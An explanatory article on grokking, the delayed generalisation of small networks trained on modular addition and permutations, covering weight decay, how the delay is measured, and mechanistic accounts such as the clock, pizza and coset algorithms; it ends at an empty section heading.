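# Grokking: how networks move from memorising to generalising, and how weight decay sets the timing

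## What is grokking, and how is the delay measured?

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network answers its training examples correctly early in training, performs close to chance on other examples for a long time afterwards, and then learns to answer those too. The name comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company OpenAI whose 2021 workshop version first described the effect. Robert Heinlein coined the verb "grok" in a 1961 novel. According to Communications of the ACM, it means to understand something so profoundly that one essentially merges with it.

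Training works by reducing a measure of error on the training examples, but that error is already close to zero during the delay between fitting those examples and generalising to new ones. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) ask what drives the improvement if the training error does not.

### A table with missing cells

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit examples with known answers. Researchers train the network on some of the available examples, the training set, and use the rest, the test set, to check whether it also answers new examples correctly. Many grokking papers call the test set the validation set. A network can do well on the training set by memorising, which means that its weights give the right answer for each training example without a rule that extends to others.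 A network generalises if it also does well on the test set.

The standard task for studying grokking is modular addition. The network is given a and b and must predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, the pair 60 and 50 gives 13. A table of 97 rows and 97 columns holds all 9,409 possible pairs, and the training set is a random selection of filled cells. Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, for instance, Manir and Rupa (2026) train on 1,882 cells and test on the other 7,527.

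The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or ordering. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that the OpenAI team gave it only worked examples, without mentioning 97 or remainders. Adding modulo 96 and multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 are therefore the same task for the network, because relabelling the symbols turns one table into the other.

For each question, the network produces 97 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. Its answer is the one with the largest logit. Accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly, and random guessing gives about 1%. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the largest other logit, so the network is right when the margin is positive.

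Accuracy changes only when some margin crosses zero, and training needs a quantity that responds to small changes in the weights. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss (some of the theoretical work uses squared error instead). A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer c, averaged over examples:

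p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),  loss = −log p(c)

Loss can change while accuracy stays the same, and this happens in grokking. If all 97 logits are equal, the loss is 4.57. If the correct logit is 5 above all the others, the answer is right and the loss is 0.50. Raising that margin to 10 reduces the loss to 0.004 but leaves accuracy unchanged. Training loss can therefore keep falling long after training accuracy has reached 100%. On the test set, larger logits can increase the loss. A wrong answer whose logit is 10 above the rest gives a loss of about 10, more than twice the loss from equal logits, but it lowers accuracy no more than any other wrong answer.

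### Weight decay in its two forms

Write θ for the full list of weights and L(θ) for the training loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each update steps the other way, by an amount that the learning rate η sets:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using a gradient estimated from a small batch of examples. The weight norm, ‖θ‖, is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Larger weights generally give larger logits, so a network that already fits every training example can lower its loss further just by increasing its weights. Weight decay counters this growth by pulling every weight towards zero at each step, with strength λ.

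Coupled weight decay, also known as L2 regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss, which becomes L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖². The gradient of the penalty is λθ, and the update turns into

θ ← θ − η (∇L(θ) + λθ) = (1 − ηλ) θ − η ∇L(θ)

Decoupled weight decay multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) at each update, without adding a term to the loss. For plain SGD the two forms are identical, as the right-hand side shows.

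They differ for Adam, the optimiser behind many grokking experiments. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves each weight by m divided by the square root of v, so that every weight has its own step size. With coupled decay the term λθ enters both averages and undergoes the same division, and a weight with a history of large gradients decays less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the division. The result is AdamW:

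θ ← (1 − ηλ) θ − η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. They also proved that no coupled penalty can reproduce decoupled decay once an optimiser rescales the weights unequally. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) extends the warning to SGD with momentum, which steps along an accumulated average of past gradients.

Papers define λ differently. Loshchilov and Hutter shrink the weights by a factor of 1 − λ per update, without the learning rate, whereas Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, use the 1 − ηλ written above. Power and colleagues report a weight decay of 1 with a learning rate of 0.001. The first convention would multiply the weights by zero at every update, while the second removes 0.1% each time, so that with no gradient to oppose it the weights would halve about every 690 updates. The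 survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola omits the factor of one half from the penalty, which doubles the pull towards zero for the same λ. Values of λ also can't be compared directly between optimisers. Manir and Rupa use a default λ of 0.002 with SGD and 1 with AdamW, which is 500 times larger, but because their learning rates also differ, ηλ is only 50 times larger in the AdamW runs.

### The OpenAI experiments

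Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters (not counting those that encode the symbols). Each example was an equation a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation, and only the answer c counted towards loss and accuracy. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the possible equations in the training set. Division here undoes multiplication, so 1/2 is 49 because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 updates. Test accuracy showed very little generalisation until 100,000 updates and came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

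In the same run, test loss rose between about 100 and 100,000 updates before it began to fall again. Accuracy hardly moved for most of that time, so the network was probably assigning more and more confidence to wrong answers. The run fits a definition of grokking's plateau based on accuracy, in which the plateau is the stretch where training accuracy is near 100% and test accuracy is still low. It does not fit Bertolotti and Cazzola's definition, a phase in which both training and test loss stagnate.

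Researchers already knew that test loss can fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent. Power and colleagues thought the pattern they saw might be something else, because the second descent came tens of thousands of passes through the data after the training loss first became very small, and because accuracy showed no matching dip.

The size of the training set strongly affects when a network generalises. Power and colleagues measured this using the 120 permutations of five objects, where the task is to work out which permutation results from applying two in succession. When the network trained on about 25–30% of the data, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of all possible pairs, and the rate holds across the whole range, a network trained on 25% of the pairs needs five to seven and a half times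 as many updates as one trained on 30%. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 updates and tended to fall as the data shrank. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose closer together, and late generalisation was typical only near the smallest training sets from which the network could generalise within its budget of updates. Grokking therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the task, which is why Manir and Rupa chose a training share of 20%.

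The network never generalised on some operations. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples, even when they covered 95% of the table. It did generalise on a rule that divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even, so the operation does not have to be mathematically clean. The network tended to need less data to generalise on operations where the order of x and y doesn't matter than on similar ones where it does.

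The network memorised the training data easily. In a separate test, Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. Training accuracy still reached 100% at about the same point as before, and up to 1,000 of these wrong answers did little damage to generalisation. A network of this size has far more capacity than it needs to memorise the table, and the team concluded that its ability to generalise at all needs an explanation.

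They also compared ways of encouraging it, again on the permutation task and with a budget of 100,000 updates. The variants included:

- Adam with the exact gradient over the whole training set, and Adam with small batches
- random noise on the updates or on the weights
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- learning rates about three times higher and lower than the default
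- AdamW with a decay of 1, towards zero or towards the network's starting weights

Weight decay towards zero had by far the largest effect, more than halving the data needed compared with most other interventions. Decay towards the starting weights also helped, but less. The team inferred that weight decay helps partly, but not entirely, because small weights suit such tasks. Adding noise was useful too, and the learning rate had to fall within a range of about one order of magnitude. Training on a large enough share of the table produced some generalisation even without weight decay or added noise.

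This comparison measures how much data each method needs to generalise within a fixed amount of training, which is related to the delay but distinct from it. All the methods fitted the training set within 1,000 to 10,000 updates, but the curves do not show how long each one then took to generalise.

In a preliminary experiment in the appendix, the team trained networks from different random starts until about half had reached high test accuracy, then measured how sharply the loss rose when they disturbed the weights. Sharpness and test accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.80, so networks in flatter regions of the loss tended to generalise. Because the networks were measured at only one point in training, the result doesn't show whether flatness comes before generalisation or along with it.

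According to the appendix, Power and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 for most runs. For the division run with the million-update wait, they used Adam with no weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The best-known example of grokking therefore comes from training without weight decay, which later descriptions sometimes omit. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a preprint, says the original work showed that weight decay "proved essential". The division run contradicts this, and the comparison of methods supports only the weaker claim that decay helped a great deal.

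### Where to stop the clock

Two threshold crossings define the delay. The fitting time is the first update at which training accuracy reaches some chosen level, the generalisation time is the first update at which test accuracy reaches its own level, and the delay is the second minus the first. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, write such crossings as hitting times. For a quantity S that changes during training and a level δ,

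T_δ(S) = inf { t ≥ 0 : S(t) ≥ δ }

which is the earliest time at which S reaches δ, and infinity if it never does.

The measured delay depends heavily on which level of test accuracy marks its end. In the division run of Power and colleagues, it is on the order of 100,000 updates to the first signs of generalisation and close to 1,000,000 to near-perfect accuracy. In one modular addition run from Kim's single-author preprint *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), training accuracy reaches 100% at about 400 updates, and test accuracy passes 50% near 7,000 and 90% near 10,500. The delay is therefore about 6,600 updates measured to 50% or 10,100 measured to 90%. Kim also reports the delay as a ratio, with test accuracy passing 90% after about 26 times as many updates as the network took to fit the training data.

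Published thresholds for test accuracy range from 10% to 100%. Manir and Rupa, and Truong and colleagues, require 99% on both the training and test sets, while Notsawo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, require 100%. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, use about 95% for both. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from 99% training accuracy to 98% test accuracy and counts a negative difference as zero.

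A low threshold for test accuracy catches the start of the rise but can also catch a false start. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, used 10% for a simple feed-forward network on addition modulo 23, where guessing gives about 4%, and only for runs that went on to exceed 90%. They raised the threshold to 80% for a transformer because early crossings of 10% often reversed. A 10% threshold would fail on Manir and Rupa's example run, because test accuracy is already about 20% during the plateau. Their network fits the training data at 1,000 updates and passes 99% test accuracy at 33,000. They call the plateau accuracy near chance, though chance for 97 answers is about 1%.

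A threshold as high as 99% might never count the run Kim describes as generalising, because its test accuracy ends between 96% and 99%. Accuracy can also swing across the threshold when the learning rate is high, so *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) counts a run as generalising only once test accuracy has held at 98% for three evaluations in a row.

Some training runs end before the network generalises, so their delay is unknown. Manir and Rupa trained one network from five random starts. Four runs had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 updates, and the fifth had still not generalised when training ended at 400,000. Their mean of 72,000 excludes the fifth run and would be higher with it included. Even without that run, the mean is well above the five-run median of 32,000, because the 210,000-update delay makes up most of the total. Notsawo and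 colleagues point out that no finite run can prove that a network would never have generalised. They also apply the word grokking to every run that generalises, however short the delay, so their counts of grokking runs are not directly comparable with those in other work.

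## What does the network compute after it generalises?

A network that has generalised on modular addition adds numbers by treating them as angles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, discovered this by analysing the weights of one small transformer. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Its test accuracy was close to 100% after about 10,000 updates.

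### Addition as rotation

If the numbers 0 to p − 1 sit at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock face (p = 12), adding b to a means turning from a's position by b's angle. A full turn returns to the same position, so the result is the sum modulo p. Consecutive numbers can also sit k places apart instead of one. Each choice of k, called a frequency, gives a different arrangement, in which adding 1 means turning by the angle w = 2πk/p.

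The transformer starts by looking up a list of 128 numbers, the embedding, for each input symbol. After training, the embeddings contain cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a handful of frequencies, and likewise for b. The middle layers combine them according to the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then compares this angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

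cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The output weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc), which are constants for each c, so this last step needs only weighted sums. The logit for c is roughly Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), summed over the network's frequencies, where every coefficient α_k is positive. Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is less than 1 for any other c.

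The middle step is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Two parts of the transformer can do this. The first is attention, which mixes information from the two inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs. The second is the layer after attention, which has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

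### A case small enough to do by hand

If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer is 1, since 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 mod 7 = 1. At frequency 1, each increase of 1 adds 51.4° to the angle, which puts 3 at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62, and the second gives about 0.78. These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle of 1.

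Comparing that angle with all seven candidates gives the logits below, with each coefficient set to 1.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 is enough to pick the right answer, which is 1, but the margin is only 0.38 because 0 and 2 are next to 1 on the circle. At frequency 2, the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5. No wrong answer is next to 1 at both frequencies, so adding the two raises the margin to 1.60. Doubling the coefficient on frequency 1 alone would give a margin of 0.75. When frequency 3 is also added, every wrong answer scores −0.5 and the margin is 3.5.

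Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the next-best answers, which score 0.998. For frequency 14, the next-best answers are 8 above and 8 below the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one less than 113. Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 35, which their network also uses, gives those same answers a score of −0.990. Frequencies 14 and 35 both give scores close to 1 to answers 16 away from the right one, but frequency 52 gives those answers a negative score. If the network's five frequencies had equal coefficients, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

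### Evidence from the weights and from removing parts

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, because k and 113 − k describe the same wave. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings had appreciable weight at only six of them, and that the later layers made significant use of only five, called the network's key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

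A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, explains 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs and candidate answers. Replacing the network's logits with this sum reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5% wasn't lowering the loss.

The intermediate steps are visible too. The output weights project the neuron activations onto ten directions, two per key frequency, and cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explains 93–98% of the variance along each direction. Of the 512 neurons, 433 are each close to a simple polynomial in sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing all 433 with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. Two of the four attention heads each multiply at one frequency, and the other two mainly amplify the embedded waves.

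A good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on what fits, so the team also removed parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss markedly. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' output raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that equal logits for all 113 answers would give. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, though this was a tiny absolute improvement because the loss was already small. The paper says this removed 95% of the frequencies, but 51 out of 56 is 91%.

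Four more networks, trained from different random starts, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. One had key frequencies 40, 44 and 53, none of which the first network used.

### What is known of the memorising solution

Descriptions of the memorising solution are much vaguer. Nanda and colleagues expect it to be spread across all frequencies, so that removing a few would barely affect it, and their excluded loss relies on this. The assumption is reasonable because separately memorised answers need not form a periodic pattern, but it explains little about how the weights store them.

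Experiments with false labels give some indirect evidence. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes a two-layer network trained on data in which 10% of the answers were random. At one setting of weight decay, the network reproduced almost all the false answers and got almost all unseen pairs right, so the same weights can hold both a general rule and a list of exceptions. With five times as much decay, the network still followed the rule but no longer reproduced the false answers.

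In these runs, the loss on false answers initially fell faster than the loss on true ones. The preprint attributes this to pairs of examples that share both an input symbol and an answer, which reinforce each other early in training. No two true addition examples share both, because a and the answer together determine b, but examples with random answers sometimes do. Early fitting may therefore depend partly on associations between a single input and an answer, which are useless for addition.

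### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether every network that learns modular addition uses the multiplication described above, which they call the clock algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. In some of these networks, they fixed attention to give a and b equal weight, which left it unable to multiply.

The networks with fixed attention still placed numbers on circles, but then averaged the positions of a and b. The midpoint of the two is

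cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the answer means finding which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. This is the pizza algorithm. A pair's midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, but absolute values remove that ambiguity, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. Since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, a few such terms give

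logit(c) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The clock formula lacks the first factor. In the p = 7 example, 4 + 4 and 2 + 6 both give 1, and the clock produces the same logits for both. At frequency 1, the pizza multiplies its logits by 1 for 4 + 4 and by 0.22 for 2 + 6. Numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Using several circles makes up for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. When they kept three, it was 91.4%.

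For individual circles of that network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The team then varied how much of the learned attention to keep. Networks with little of it tended to use the pizza algorithm and those with more used the clock, and wider networks switched at a higher level of attention. However, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% test accuracy met the team's strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the team left the algorithms used by those networks for later study.

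In the preprint *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that trained networks don't use the clock at all. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron's input, before ReLU, is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), which contains no product of a-terms and b-terms. They prove that if φ equals ψ in every neuron of a given frequency, those neurons together encode exactly the pizza's midpoint. If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons encode the positions of a and b separately. The clock's rotated point can't appear at that stage in either case.

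Networks with learned attention had nearly equal phases, much like those with fixed attention. According to the appendix, the team trained 703 networks of each design on 90% of all pairs with very little weight decay, so most of them probably had no long plateau. But the team also examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in one of its groups of neurons, as a pizza disc requires.

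The original distinction relied on logits and gradients, which differ between the two published networks. On an index from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the correct logit depends less on the distance between a and b, the clock network scores 0.85 and the pizza network 0.17. That difference remains even if the networks share a first step, but a shared step weakens the case for two unrelated algorithms and raises doubt about how much of the multiplication happens in attention. Neither side disputes the circles or the small set of frequencies.

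*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives one description that covers both cases. In a pizza network trained modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to some number also responds to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is 3.93. Each frequency narrows the answer to a roughly evenly spaced set, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. The paper likens this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5, for example, identify any whole number below 15. The clock network shows the same pattern.

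### Permutations and the dispute over group operations

Modular addition is a group operation, a way of combining two elements that has a neutral element and can always be undone. So is applying one permutation after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all group operations. It assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer.

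For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case of the general one. Chughtai and colleagues tested the general algorithm on the 120 permutations of five objects. The traces from two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits cut the test loss by 70%. The sets a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied with its random start.

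Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and found a different mechanism, which works with blocks of permutations called cosets. The 24 permutations that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives another of the 24. Combining each of the 24 with the same permutation from outside the subgroup gives a new coset. Five cosets, including the subgroup itself, cover all 120 permutations.

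In one example, a neuron gives the left permutation a value of 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on its block, and does the same for the right permutation using a different subgroup. The two values cancel exactly when the product has one particular object in one particular position, so if the neuron fires, that object is not in that position. There are 25 combinations of object and position, which together identify any permutation of five objects.

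Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and tested the proposal by altering them. Flipping the sign of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, while flipping only one reduced it to 0%, as expected if the two inputs must cancel. Another test replaced ReLU with the absolute value. ReLU outputs zero when the inputs add up to a negative number as well as when they cancel, so the change should help if the proposal is right. The average loss fell from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the matrix algorithm does not predict.

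The team found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that only tracks whether a permutation is even or odd. They also showed that counting the blocks shared by two permutations gives scores that correlate with the traces. The 84.8% figure is therefore consistent with both accounts, but the interventions favour the coset account, at least for this architecture and these groups.

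The coset mechanism can't apply exactly to addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the group has only two subgroups, the identity alone and the whole group, so it has no useful cosets. The closest equivalent is the evenly spaced sets found modulo 59, which is also prime.

### Why training finds Fourier modes

Waves can represent modular addition. To explain why gradient descent arrives at them, *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, an unreviewed preprint, derives the waves from the training data. Each neuron in its two-layer network has three lists of weights, u, v and w, with one number for each value of a, b and c respectively.

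The derivation assumes that the weights start small, so a few leading terms dominate the gradient. The simplest terms depend on how often each answer occurs with a given value of a. In a complete addition table every answer occurs equally often, so these terms cancel. The next terms depend on which combinations of b and c occur with a given value of a. Since c = (a + b) mod p, these terms amount to shifting a list of p numbers by a places.

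Shifting a wave gives the same wave with a different phase. Waves are the only patterns with this property for every shift, or in the language of linear algebra, they are the shifts' common eigenvectors. If û, v̂ and ŵ are complex numbers giving the size and phase of one frequency in the three lists, the leading terms give

dû/dt ≈ C ŵ v̂* − λû,  dv̂/dt ≈ C ŵ û* − λv̂,  dŵ/dt ≈ C û v̂ − λŵ

where C is a positive constant and the star flips the sign of the phase. No other frequency appears in these equations, so each one develops independently. Each of the three numbers grows in proportion to the product of the other two, which makes the growth speed up, and the frequency with the best random start comes to dominate the neuron. If no frequency starts strongly enough, the weight decay term λ shrinks the neuron towards zero. The phases of û and v̂ also come to add up to the phase of ŵ, which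 is the alignment that makes a neuron favour c = a + b.

To check this, the preprint compares full training with the simplified equations for 50 neurons on addition modulo 7, using the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted the right one for 93% of those. The activation function also matters, because the terms that produce waves require it to have some curvature at zero. Networks with linear or tanh activations, which have no curvature there, generalised poorly, while those with squared activations did well. ReLU also worked, although the derivation doesn't cover it because of its kink at zero.

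The preprint does not claim that its approximation holds throughout training, and its main experiments trained on 80% of the table, far more than is usual for producing a long delay before generalisation. It therefore explains the form of the solution better than its timing.

A different operation provides a stronger test of this reasoning, because the prediction can come before the experiment. Exclusive or (XOR) compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, the same reasoning predicts patterns made only of +1 and −1, known as the Hadamard basis, instead of smooth waves. Networks trained on XOR did develop neurons dominated by one of these patterns, and a neuron's three weight lists tended to share the same pattern.

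## Does the generalising circuit form gradually or suddenly?

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the generalising circuit grows gradually and is largely in place before test accuracy rises, even though the steepness of that rise makes grokking look sudden. They identified the Fourier algorithm in a finished network, then measured how much of it the same network contained at earlier points in training.

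### Restricted and excluded loss

For each possible answer, the network's logits for all pairs of a and b form a 113-by-113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of terms, each the product of a wave in a and a wave in b. Each key frequency w gives four of these terms (the cosine or sine of wa multiplied by the cosine or sine of wb), so the five key frequencies give 20.

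To compute restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues kept only these 20 terms and a constant term, turned them back into logits and calculated the loss as usual. A low restricted loss means the key frequencies alone are enough to give the right answers, so the measure isolates the generalising circuit.

Excluded loss is the opposite measure, the loss on the training examples alone after deleting the key frequencies and keeping everything else. While it is low, the network can still answer its training examples without the generalising circuit, presumably because it has memorised them. Once it is high, the network depends on the circuit even for examples it fitted much earlier in training.

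### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide their main run into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which in this run is also one update.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
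| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The generalising circuit forms gradually, over 8,000 of the 14,000 epochs. Training loss and test loss both stay flat during this time, even as the network relies less on memorisation and more on the general rule to answer its training examples. Test accuracy jumps only in the cleanup phase, after the circuit has formed.

The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and drops sharply during cleanup, when the weights also become concentrated on fewer frequencies. The team interprets this as weight decay first favouring the circuit and then removing what is left of the memorising solution.

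The last two phases, circuit formation and cleanup, are less distinct than their names suggest. Restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, so the circuit is still improving when test accuracy jumps. Excluded loss, the measure designed to track memorisation, has already levelled off by then. The evidence that cleanup removes memorised answers therefore comes mainly from the weights, which shrink and become concentrated on fewer frequencies.

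Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on permutations of five objects, using the traces of the network's final matrices in place of the key frequencies. They found the same three phases, partly overlapping, and test accuracy again rose during cleanup. In their main network, the component that tracks only whether a permutation is even or odd appeared around epoch 250, and the component that contributes most to the network's output appeared around epoch 50,000. In a separate run, the network learned two components at different times and test performance improved in two steps, which shows that a circuit with several parts can produce several jumps.

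They also reported final losses for seven groups, which allow a check on the method. If restricted loss captures the whole circuit, it should end up no higher than test loss. This was true for permutations of five objects in simple feed-forward networks, where restricted loss averaged 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ and test loss 1.0 × 10⁻⁵. But for transformers adding modulo 113, restricted loss averaged 0.021 and test loss 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. A loss of 0.021 is tiny compared with the 4.73 that equal logits would give, but it means the deleted terms were helping in at least one of the four networks averaged.

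If Stander and colleagues are right that permutation networks use cosets, restricted loss can fall at the right time even when it is based on the wrong algorithm. Restricted loss is better evidence of when a general solution develops than of how it works.

### How steady growth produces a jump

Accuracy depends only on whether each example's margin is above or below zero, so it can jump even if the margins grow steadily. Suppose ten test examples have margins that start at −6.45, −6.35 and so on up to −5.55, and every margin grows by 1 per 1,000 updates. The loss in the table is calculated as if each example had only two possible answers, one right and one wrong.

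| Updates | Average margin | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 3,000 | −3.0 | 0% | 3.05 |
| 5,000 | −1.0 | 0% | 1.32 |
| 5,500 | −0.5 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 6,000 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 6,500 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.48 |
| 9,000 | 3.0 | 100% | 0.05 |

Accuracy goes from 0% to 100% within 1,000 updates because all the margins are close together and cross zero at about the same time, not because anything in the network speeds up at 5,500 updates. If the margins had started further apart, at −10.5, −9.5 and so on up to −1.5, accuracy would have risen by 10 percentage points every 1,000 updates. The steepness of an accuracy curve therefore depends on both how similar the test examples are and how quickly the network is changing. Modular addition probably produces a steep curve because every pair depends on the same few frequencies.

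This doesn't fully explain the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Test loss in the example falls from the start, but in their run it stayed flat for 8,000 epochs and then dropped. The margins on unseen pairs can't have been growing steadily during that time, even though the circuit was. Something must have offset the circuit's contribution, probably interference from memorised answers.

Removing memorised answers can't fully explain the sharp fall in loss either. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a number of epochs. These networks had not fitted their training data first, so the sharp fall must have come at least partly from how the circuit itself grows. One possible reason is the feedback between layers described in the previous section.

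### A different timeline in two-layer networks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also describe memorisation followed by two further stages, but they place the fall in test loss at a different point. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, using AdamW with a weight decay of 2. They prove results about how frequencies compete within a neuron early in training, but they identify the three stages from this experiment's curves.

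During memorisation, the weight norm grows quickly and all the frequencies in a neuron grow at different rates. The network first fits pairs whose mirror image is also in the training set, such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs temporarily falls to zero. By the end of the stage it has fitted both kinds. He and colleagues call the result a perturbed Fourier solution, meaning that the frequencies of the final solution are already present but mixed with others.

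In the first generalisation stage, the strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the weaker ones, and test loss drops sharply. The second stage begins near update 10,000. Weight decay then dominates, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

The two accounts agree that the network memorises first, that the frequencies it will eventually use strengthen over a long period, and that weight decay removes the rest. But Nanda et al. saw test loss fall in the last phase, as the weights shrank quickly, whereas He et al. saw it fall in the middle stage, while the weight norm was still growing. A shrinking norm therefore can't be a general requirement for the drop in test loss. He et al.'s account also has no long period in which a circuit develops while test loss stays flat.

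Differences in the experiments may explain some of this. He and colleagues used a learning rate ten times lower, and each update shrank the weights by 0.02%, compared with 0.1% in the transformer run. Their network also adds the two inputs before doing anything else, so it always gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. With 75% of pairs in the training set, about 72% of the test pairs also appear there in reverse order. Memorisation alone should get those test pairs right, and He and colleagues confirm that it does. Only the remaining 28% or so test generalisation, and the run lacks the low plateau in test accuracy seen in the transformer run.

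### Measuring progress without knowing the answer

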